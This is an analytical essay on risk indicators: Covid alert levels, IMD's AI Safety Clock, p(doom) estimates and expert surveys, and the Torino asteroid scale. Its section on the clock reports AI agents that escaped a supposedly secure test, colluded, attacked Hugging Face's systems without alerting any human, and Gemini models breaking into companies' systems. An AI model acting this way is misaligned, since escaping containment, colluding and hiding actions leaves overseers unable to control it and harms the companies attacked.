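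Multiplying R by the number of people infected gives a useful figure, the size of the next round of infections, because each infected person infects R others on average. With 183,000 people infected, the next round is about 128,000 if R is 0.7 and 549,000 if R is 3. The result depends on both numbers, so neither is enough alone. New Statesman pointed out that R had been above 1 in Germany for four days without alarming scientists there, because so few people had the disease.

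The plus sign may only have meant "and". Johnson posted that day that R and the number of cases would "primarily" determine the level, which leaves room for judgement. Prospect's *What exactly is the R number and how useful is it?* (2020) mocked the mathematics but agreed that these were the two most relevant factors. If so, the alert level was an ordinary headline score that experts would agree on by discussion, and the slide presented it as a composite index. Ahuja, in *Boris Johnson’s Covid-19 threat alert system is a parody of mathematical precision*, called this "number theatre" and thought it distracted people from the lack of clear guidance. Nerlich (2020), who studies how people talk about science, judged the slides a failure of communication.

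Even a correct formula would have relied on poor data. James Ball, who also criticised the Doomsday Clock, wrote that few people thought anyone could track R from day to day. In *The R-number*, he warned that noticing a rise a few days too late could be calamitous.

### Easing lockdown at level four

The government's chart matched each alert level to a policy, pairing level four with the restrictions then in force and level three with relaxing them gradually. Johnson said the country had been at level four and could begin to move in steps towards three.

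On 1 June, England let groups of six people meet outdoors and reopened primary schools to some year groups while the alert level was still four. The United Kingdom's four chief medical officers didn't lower it to three until 19 June. Someone who took the chart literally would have expected the level to fall before restrictions eased.

Ministers may have had good reasons. They had a separate list of five conditions for easing lockdown, which also covered matters such as testing and protective equipment. The New Statesman argued that the economy, mental wellbeing and ordinary politics were also influencing the decisions, and that ministers should admit it. A government can properly consider all of these when it reopens schools, but none of them was in the equation. People who had learned that R and infections would decide the alert level, and that the level would decide the rules, could see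 in June that decisions were not being made that way.

The terrorism levels avoid this problem because their main users already have instructions. When JTAC raises the level to critical, a stadium's security manager can follow a rehearsed plan and start searching bags. A family watching Johnson in May 2020 had no such plan and wanted to know whether they could visit a grandmother. That depended on the law, so the alert level gave them nothing further to do.

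The Covid scale was easier to check in one respect. The government had published the policy that went with each level, so anyone could see when it departed from that policy. Stadiums and stations keep their security measures secret, for good reason, so outsiders can't tell whether a change in the terrorism level affects them.

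## The AI Safety Clock: minutes to midnight for uncontrolled AI

The AI Safety Clock uses minutes to midnight to show how close its makers think the world is to losing control of artificial intelligence. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched it in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. It has since moved four times, always toward midnight, and reached 18 minutes in March 2026. IMD (2024) named the Doomsday Clock as its inspiration. The Doomsday Clock covers several dangers, so an official who works only on AI might expect a clock devoted to AI to be more useful.

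### What midnight stands for

Midnight on this clock represents what IMD calls "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" (UAGI). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, an uncontrolled version would work unsupervised in many settings and could act on the physical world.

Midnight on the AI Safety Clock is the point at which an uncontrolled AI system could do significant harm. Reaching that point would be dangerous even if the harm came later or never.

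IMD has described midnight in several ways. Michael Wade, the IMD professor who created the clock, wrote in TIME in October 2024 that midnight was when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (UAGI) could threaten humanity's existence. A year later, IMD (2025) called it the moment when UAGI could become "uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests". The launch press release, reprinted as Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, listed possible harms ranging from AI control of nuclear weapons to the manipulation of social networks. Wade's TIME article described AI-powered misinformation as already happening. So the mildest harm on the list may have begun before the clock launched, while the worst could be decades away.

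### Three dimensions and a brake

IMD judges AI on three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI systems reason and solve problems, autonomy is how far they work without people, and execution is their ability to act on the world, for example through robots, power grids or weapons. In IMD's example, a sophisticated system finds a weakness in the financial markets. If the system is also autonomous, it could exploit the weakness before anyone notices.

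IMD argues that even a sophisticated and autonomous AI poses only a limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. This is plausible, and if it's true, averaging the scores for each dimension could overstate the risk. For example, an AI that scored 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 9 for autonomy and 1 for execution would average 6.3, but the lowest score, 1, would be a better summary of its danger. IMD has not said what rule it uses to combine the dimensions, or whether it uses one. In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade wrote that the danger grows exponentially when an AI becomes independent of people, but he gave no equation.

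Wade wrote that the clock moves away from midnight each time governments adopt meaningful safeguards. He said that the European Union's AI Act had helped to push it back, while the governor of California had moved it closer by vetoing an AI safety bill. Neither change appeared in the published time. The AI Act became law the month before the clock's launch, and the time stayed at 29 minutes from the launch until December. IMD has never moved the published time away from midnight.

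### From news feeds to minutes

IMD is fairly open about what goes into the clock. Its researchers use a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with their own desk research and expert opinion. They list the topics they cover, such as new models, chips, robots, weapons and company safety policies. When they move the clock, they publish a long article explaining why.

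The clock's page gives no score for any dimension, no weights and no rule for turning scores into minutes. Neither do the articles that explained the moves of December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026. They also omit how many experts took part and how much they disagreed. Wade told TIME readers that "it's based on hard data", but IMD describes quantifying the three dimensions as an aspiration. Without a stated rule, the clock is a headline score, not a composite index. The Covid slide at least showed a formula that viewers could test and find absurd. Even with access to all 3,470 news feeds, no one could work out whether the clock should stand at 18 minutes or 25.

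The feeds have their own weakness because they count what people publish about AI. When IMD (2024) first moved the clock's hand, it cited the alarming number of significant developments in a short period. But frequent product launches add to the feeds whether or not the products are dangerous, while accidents that companies keep quiet don't appear in them.

IMD has a good argument for using several experts. Research shows that combining the judgements of people with different expertise usually improves accuracy, especially if they work independently. The same argument is a reason to publish the separate judgements. Five experts who chose 17, 18, 18, 18 and 19 minutes would average 18, and so would five who chose 10, 15, 18, 20 and 27. An official should trust the first average more, but the clock would show 18 minutes in both cases.

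### Five readings in eighteen months

The dial covers a single hour, from 11 p.m. to midnight, and not the twelve hours of an ordinary clock. These are the readings so far. The "agents" in the last column are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Share of the hour gone | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | 52% | Rapid advances in language models, early experiments with agents |
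| 18 December 2024 | 26 | 57% | Better agents, open-source models, AI companies' deals with the defence industry |
| 25 February 2025 | 24 | 60% | Cheap, powerful models such as China's DeepSeek, heavy investment, American deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
| 19 September 2025 | 20 | 67% | GPT-5 and other new models, agents in large companies, AI in weapons and infrastructure |
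| 16 March 2026 | 18 | 70% | Four major models in 25 days, agents in everyday office software, robots, military AI |

These changes are real, and most people would agree that AI was more capable in 2026 than in 2024. The direction of the hand is therefore easy to defend, but the size of each step is harder to justify. In September 2025 IMD wrote that AI agents had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and moved the hand four minutes. Six months later IMD (2026) described the same crossing in almost the same words, called it the defining change of the latest period, and moved the hand another two minutes. Agents certainly spread further in those six months, but if IMD can report the same crossing twice, the threshold is poorly defined.

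IMD called the four-minute move its biggest so far and took the first year's nine minutes as a sign of the "accelerating pace of risk escalation". The move was large partly because IMD had waited almost seven months to make it. The hand's average speed has fallen, from about one minute a month up to December 2024 to 0.9 from then up to February 2025, then 0.6 up to September 2025 and 0.3 up to March 2026. If the minutes measured risk, this would mean that risk was growing more slowly, not faster as IMD claimed.

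### Why midnight isn't due in 2028

The AI Safety Clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months. At that pace, it would cover the remaining 18 minutes in about 30 more months, reaching midnight around September 2028.

The first problem with this date is that it depends on which part of the record is extrapolated. At the rate of the first three months, one minute a month, the clock would reach midnight in September 2027. At the rate of the last six months, one minute every three months, it would reach midnight in September 2030. The clock may instead lose a fixed share of its remaining time in each period. After the first 18 months, 62 percent of the original 29 minutes was left. If the clock kept losing 38 percent of its remaining time every 18 months, it would show about 11 minutes in September 2027 and 7 minutes in March 2029, and it would never reach midnight.

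The scale is probably only ordinal, so more data wouldn't settle the matter. Nobody has shown that a minute on this clock represents the same amount of danger at 11:35 as at 11:45. If the readings mean only that each date was more dangerous than the one before, IMD could have labelled them 29, 28, 27, 26 and 25 without losing any information. The same extrapolation would then put midnight more than nine years after March 2026. The labels 29, 20, 12, 6 and 2 would keep the same order but put midnight about six weeks after that date.

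IMD doesn't make this extrapolation, and describes the clock as "a signal of trends" that does not predict dates. But the clock's makers treat the minutes as distances when they explain them. In December 2024, IMD argued that a three-minute move was "a major bump" because the dial covers only an hour. Two months earlier, Wade had told TIME readers that if uncontrolled AGI was on the horizon, the world was "about halfway there".

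That remark describes the dial correctly, since 31 of the 60 minutes had passed. Applying it to AI requires a starting point, and IMD doesn't explain what the world was like at 11 p.m. If the hour began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, the first 31 minutes took 68 years. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they took 22 months. A minister who heard "halfway" and assumed the same pace could have expected the second half to last about 64 years or about 21 months, depending on the starting point.

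The AI Safety Clock is modeled on the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock, but the two use different scales and define midnight differently. The AI Safety Clock's 18 minutes is almost 13 times as long as the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds, but this ratio doesn't show that AI is the smaller worry.

### Two minutes for two continents

The clock's March 2026 move shows what a single time can hide. In the six months before, capability rose on all three of IMD's dimensions. xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model within 25 days. Microsoft put agents in the Windows taskbar, and factories began to use humanoid robots. In one study IMD cited, AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated nuclear crises.

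Governments went in opposite directions. In the EU, the ban on certain uses of AI became enforceable, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. In December 2025, Finland became the first member state with full enforcement powers. That same month, President Trump signed an order that aimed to override US state AI laws and set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove the safeguards on its models for military use or lose its contract, and the company refused.

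IMD combined these developments into a single two-minute move toward midnight, and readers can't tell from that total how much each one counted. Its experts may have thought that new capabilities added five minutes and American policy one, while European enforcement removed four. Or they may have thought that capabilities and American policy added a minute each and the European law made no difference. A European official who believed the first explanation would hire more inspectors, because the law was offsetting most of the added risk. One who believed the second would want to rewrite the law, perhaps starting with its exemption for military AI, which IMD noted had drawn criticism.

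IMD came close to separating these effects in September 2025, when it published a table with a few words on each dimension for every reading. But the table had no column for regulation. It listed American deregulation under execution, next to weapons and robots, although deregulation doesn't make robots more capable. The March 2026 article also covered job cuts at the payments company Block and a United Nations estimate of how many women's jobs AI might automate. Neither has an obvious connection with losing control of AI, and IMD didn't say whether they counted toward the two minutes.

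### Eighteen minutes during the break-ins

In March 2026 IMD also named developments that would probably decide the clock's next move, including agents that operate continuously across organisations with hardly any human oversight and advanced models that start to coordinate with other AI systems. This was the closest IMD had come to stating criteria, though it did not assign a number of minutes to either development.

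Something close to both came to light in July. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of AI agents in what was supposed to be a secure test. The agents had coordinated to break out and then attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wrote in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that hundreds of agents had colluded and none had tried to alert a human. In September OpenAI disclosed further breaches, and Google announced that its Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May.

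The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September, and IMD seems not to have moved it since. If so, the reading was almost nine months old by December, the longest gap in the clock's history. The Doomsday Clock also stood still during the Cuban missile crisis, but IMD advertises real-time monitoring and promises to update its clock "regularly or as developments necessitate". IMD has acted quickly before, moving the clock in February 2025, ten weeks after the previous change.

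Leaving the clock unchanged is defensible. ICTjournal's *Le test de piratage par IA d’OpenAI dérape* (2026) reported that politicians wanted an emergency stop for AI systems after the Hugging Face attack, while several experts thought people were exaggerating the attack's importance. In October, 225 researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about such incidents, covered in La Télé's *IA : 225 chercheurs appellent à des changements immédiats de sécurité* (2026). They thought stronger procedures could have prevented the break-ins, which suggests that careless security was partly to blame. IMD might also have judged that its 18 minutes already allowed for agents of this kind. A short note saying so would have helped readers who couldn't tell whether IMD had considered the incidents or hadn't met since March.

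It is also possible that midnight had already come. The clock's page first defines UAGI as autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that definition quite well, but they don't fit the longer one further down the page, which also requires physical abilities and excellence across mental tasks. The world probably didn't pass the point of no return in July 2026, and few people would say it did. But if IMD can't be shown wrong about whether midnight has come, the clock's other readings are hard to check too.

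Officials also had to make practical decisions after the incidents, such as whether to make companies report break-outs. Borth (2026) wrote in *From a boom year on the stock market* that by late September, security incidents and calls for regulation were increasingly marking the year. The researchers' letter gave advice a regulator could use the same week, such as disconnecting dangerous tests from the internet entirely. The clock's reading of 18 minutes is not tied to any protective action. Wade's own proposals include an international agency for AI and emergency off-switches, but he made them when the clock stood at 29 minutes, and they would be just as sensible at 10 minutes.

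### IMD's defence and an outside critic

IMD says it wants the clock to "raise awareness, not alarm". It says that the numbers are there to highlight trends and start discussions, and that the clock should inform policy without dictating it. The clock may well achieve this modest aim, since a minister can grasp "18 minutes to midnight" at once, but it could do so with almost any number on it.

IMD says that trying to forecast uncontrolled AGI "is like placing a bet on the lottery" without even knowing whether a ticket exists. That is honest, but it fits badly with a countdown to midnight, which assumes that uncontrolled AGI is possible.

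IMD also contrasts its "more rigorous approach" with the probabilities of AI catastrophe given by people such as Elon Musk and Hinton, which it considers speculative and subjective. Yet its researchers use opinions of this kind as one of the clock's inputs. When IMD explained the move of December 2024, it cited forecasts from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that AGI might be only a few years away. Combining these opinions with news reports may give a better estimate than any single opinion, but IMD has published nothing that would let a reader check.

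Soon after the launch, Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* made the sharpest outside criticism. It called the clock a stale metaphor and the fear of extinction another form of AI hype that distracted people from harms such as fake nude images and badly paid workers. It argued that the Bulletin's clock is also inscrutable but is backed by many experts who publish serious work on the dangers all year, while IMD's is not. It pointed out that Wade's job depended on money from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of NEOM, the city that Saudi Arabia is trying to build in the desert.

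Gizmodo's dismissal of language models as "word calculators" has aged badly, since two years later such models were breaking into other companies' computers. The funding is a fair reason for suspicion, but the article didn't show that it had moved the clock's hand in either direction, and IMD's articles carry a notice that their views are not necessarily those of TONOMUS. IMD also has a more ordinary interest, since it sells AI courses to executives and advertises them at the bottom of the clock's page. If IMD published the score for each dimension and the rule for turning the scores into minutes, readers could check whether these interests had affected the time.

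## Percentages for AI catastrophe: does a probability say more than a clock?

People who work on AI safety often give the danger as a percentage called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began on internet forums around 2009 and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and well-known researchers began to warn about AI in public. Most people have some idea what a 10 percent chance is but not how much danger a minute represents, so a percentage looks like an improvement on 18 minutes to midnight.

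The general public discovered p(doom) in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who hadn't known that researchers routinely discuss such numbers. The article asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

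### The event, the period and the conditions

A percentage is of little use unless the forecaster says what would count as doom, by when, and under what conditions. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The choice of definition can more than double the number. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper headline used that figure, though he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent.

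Three recent estimates answer three different questions. Two come from people at Anthropic. The third comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026:

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | 25% |
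| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI could "kill all humans" | The next decade | Unclear | Over 10% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |

One person could hold all three views without contradiction. Extinction by 2036 should be less likely than things going really badly, because it is only one of the ways that could happen. Amodei's forecast is almost impossible to falsify, because people can always disagree about whether things went badly enough. Hubinger specifies an event and a period, but "over 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 90 percent.

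Press reports also differed on the conditions attached to Hubinger's estimate. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) gave none in its headline or summary. The summary of *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "over" and added that the chance applied "without proper safeguards". Officials need to know whether the estimate assumes safeguards. If the 10 percent already allows for those that companies will probably adopt, the risk without them is higher, and even a low estimate would be no reason to drop them.

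The institute's median expert put the chance of the same catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress is rapid, but 2 percent if it is slow. An official who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would arrive at 6 percent. The headline "experts put AI catastrophe at 10 percent" would omit the assumption of rapid progress.

Even professional forecasters can misstate what a forecast measures. In November 2025, a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of its expert panel, noticed that its report gave a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording.

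### Surveys and tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the most cited survey, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance above 10 percent. A journalist could therefore correctly report the researchers' estimate as 5 percent or 16 percent, or report that nearly half of them put the chance above 10 percent.

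The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked a slightly reworded version of the question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants exchanged arguments and could win money for persuading others. The median AI expert ended with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. *Subjective-probability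 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's forecasts.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent, a ratio of about 170. To count as an existential catastrophe, an event had to cause extinction or keep the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60 percent of people dying within five years, the groups gave 32 percent and 1 percent, a ratio of 32. This suggests that the sceptics' first estimate was so low partly because they doubted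 that anything could be so bad for so long.

Two newer studies cover smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The experts still put five risks above 10 percent when they assumed practical precautions were in place.

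"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A computer failure that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the estimate as a one-in-five chance that AI would either learn to make dangerous weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". It gave the full definition further down, after most readers had probably formed an impression.

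Adding the 24 risks together would also be a mistake, because they overlap heavily. One attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under several headings. The chance of at least one catastrophe might therefore be not much above 21.5 percent, whereas it would be 85 percent if 18 of the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides a rough check. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that a single AI-caused event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031. The other panel gave a higher chance, over a slightly shorter period, to a category whose threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. That category's broad "intangible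 damage" clause may explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that at least one panel's numbers are imprecise. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

### Why two computer scientists would ignore the numbers

Even some of the people who give these percentages have little confidence in them. In August 2026, Hinton repeated an estimate of 10 to 20 percent but told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess".

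*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the fullest argument for keeping such guesses out of government. It argues that an official who restricts what people may do must be able to justify the restriction to them, and that a number alone is not a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for a method that could provide one.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths from AI so far don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*,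 the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's AI.

A trusted theory can take the place of past cases in estimating a risk. Nobody has seen a very large asteroid strike, but physicists can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. No such theory covers technical progress and how governments respond to it, which leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the published reasons for the tournament's forecasts and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and kill everybody by accident.

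A forecaster's good track record does not show that their estimates for rare events can be trusted. To illustrate this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent, which is 10,000 times too high. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two would differ on only one event in a hundred, and the scoring penalty each time would be tiny. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of ranking the better forecaster first.

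That enormous number comes from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If the pair forecast only one-in-a-million events, normally none of 300 would happen, and that record would favour the better forecaster by about 20 to 1. Somebody could therefore test forecasters on rare but countable events, such as fires at particular factories. The harder problem is that forecasters who are right about factory fires may not be right about superintelligence.

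Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They add that scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for giving 0 percent to an event that happens than for guessing slightly too high, so an unsure forecaster will lean upwards. This last point is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent should say about 5 percent, which is the right number to use in a decision even if it looks high.

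### The forecasters' replies

In a response from Metaculus, a website where people publish and score predictions, Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly. It also argued that probabilities supplement scenarios and written judgements. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that disagreements about policy are much harder to discuss without probabilities. If two advisers both call the risk "serious", a minister may not notice that one means 0.1 percent and the other 20 percent.

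Accountability is a good argument for forecasts of AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts. It is a weaker argument for forecasts of extinction, because no record exists to check them against. Karger's argument holds even if every number is a guess, because it requires only that the numbers show what people believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make things worse. A reader of the original essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also work if the risk turns out to be high. The objection seems right, because a lack of evidence counts against a confident 0.01 percent as much as against a confident 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict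 others' freedom carry the burden of proof, but that political principle doesn't make the low estimate any more accurate.

### What a quiet decade would show

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 10 percent. The usual way to compare them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it.

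Suppose the decade passes without a catastrophe. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so the evidence favours the first by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An official who began by trusting them equally would now put 52 percent of her trust in the first and 48 percent in the second. She would have learned almost nothing in ten years about which forecaster to trust. Sandberg similarly found that decades without a nuclear war are weak evidence about the yearly risk.

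If both forecasters repeated their numbers every ten years and nothing happened, the ratio would take about 310 years to reach 20 to 1. It would take longer if the second forecaster could explain why nothing had happened. Hubinger said that present risks are low and that the danger lies with future systems, so several safe years would not contradict him if those systems had not yet arrived.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the second forecaster by 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10 to 1. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would survive to use that evidence.

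### Scoring nearer forecasts

Researchers can get answers sooner by scoring the same people on questions that resolve within a few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve out of the 172 in the 2022 tournament. Almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6 percent. That result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, a much larger ratio than a decade without a catastrophe could give either group.

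Results on three language-model benchmarks also favored the experts. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this would count one surprise four times, because the same improvement in AI systems caused all four results. Over the full set of 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change.

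The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so these results don't show whose p(doom) to trust.

To carry a good score over to p(doom), an official has to assume that the same skill or knowledge drives both forecasts. The assumption is easier to judge after splitting the estimate in two:

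chance of catastrophe = chance of very powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it exists

A sceptic might put the first part at 20 percent and the second at 5 percent, which multiply to give 1 percent. If several years of fast progress persuade her to raise the first part to 80 percent, her overall estimate rises to 4 percent. Short-term forecasts can correct the first part in this way, but they leave the second part, the chance that people could not keep such an AI under control, at 5 percent. The superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but they might still be right about the chance of losing control.

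Newer forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert, answering in April and May 2026, expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The experts had rated this outcome more likely than not, but if they had spread their 60 percent evenly over the 15 years to 2040, they gave each year only about 4 percent, and the solution came less than a year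 after the report.

An official would learn more about the second part of the calculation from forecasts of harm. The institute's 2026 panel predicted that Americans would report $31 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. That prediction can be checked against the FBI's figures. Other questions need careful wording. The panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

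### What an official can do with 10 percent

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from a senior Anthropic researcher take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Inside an AI company, the same number may only mean that the speaker is very unsure. Even people who know the subject disagree about whether a given percentage is large. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their number were about a thousand times lower.

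A probability is more useful than a clock for deciding whether to pay for a policy, because it lets policymakers compare the policy's expected benefit with its cost, which they can't do with a reading such as 18 minutes to midnight. Suppose a rule that makes companies test their models would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster by a quarter. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the rule saves an expected $5 billion, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 2 percent, it saves only $0.5 billion. The break-even point is 8 percent, so a minister doesn't need an exact figure, only a view on whether the chance is above or below 8 percent.

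The method works less well for extinction. Some people put an almost unlimited value on the generations that would never be born. Even a minute probability of extinction then outweighs any downside of trying to prevent it, so the calculation gives the same answer for 10 percent as for one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

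For the $100 billion disaster, the two expert panels' figures of 21.5 percent and about 16 percent are both above 8 percent, so a minister who accepted either as a rough guide would adopt the rule. She would also be assuming that testing cuts the risk by a quarter, which is itself a guess. If the true chance were a third of the first panel's figure, or about 7 percent, the rule would cost more than it saved. Reaching 2030 without a disaster would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because that outcome is just 1.2 times as likely at 7 percent as at 21.5 percent.

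## Levels with published criteria: asteroid impacts and AI loss of control

Astronomers use the Torino Scale to tell the public how much attention an asteroid deserves. Like other headline scores, it gives a single number, in this case from 0 to 10, but two calculated values determine that number, so no panel has to agree on it. Several writers have tried something similar for AI. The most detailed attempt is a set of warning levels published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank.

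### Eleven levels from two numbers

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the scale. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999 at a meeting in Turin, or Torino in Italian. The two numbers are the chance that an object will hit the Earth on a particular date and the energy of the impact, which depends on the object's size and speed. According to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, an asteroid the size of a basketball court could be as explosive as a one-megaton nuclear bomb, while one a kilometre wide would be tens of thousands of times more explosive.

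This is a shortened version of the official wording, which NASA publishes:

| Level | Zone | Meaning | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage | Nobody |
| 1 | Green | A collision is extremely unlikely | No need for public attention |
| 2 | Yellow | A collision is very unlikely | Astronomers |
| 3, 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of local destruction (3) or regional devastation (4) | Astronomers, and also the public and officials if the date is less than ten years away |
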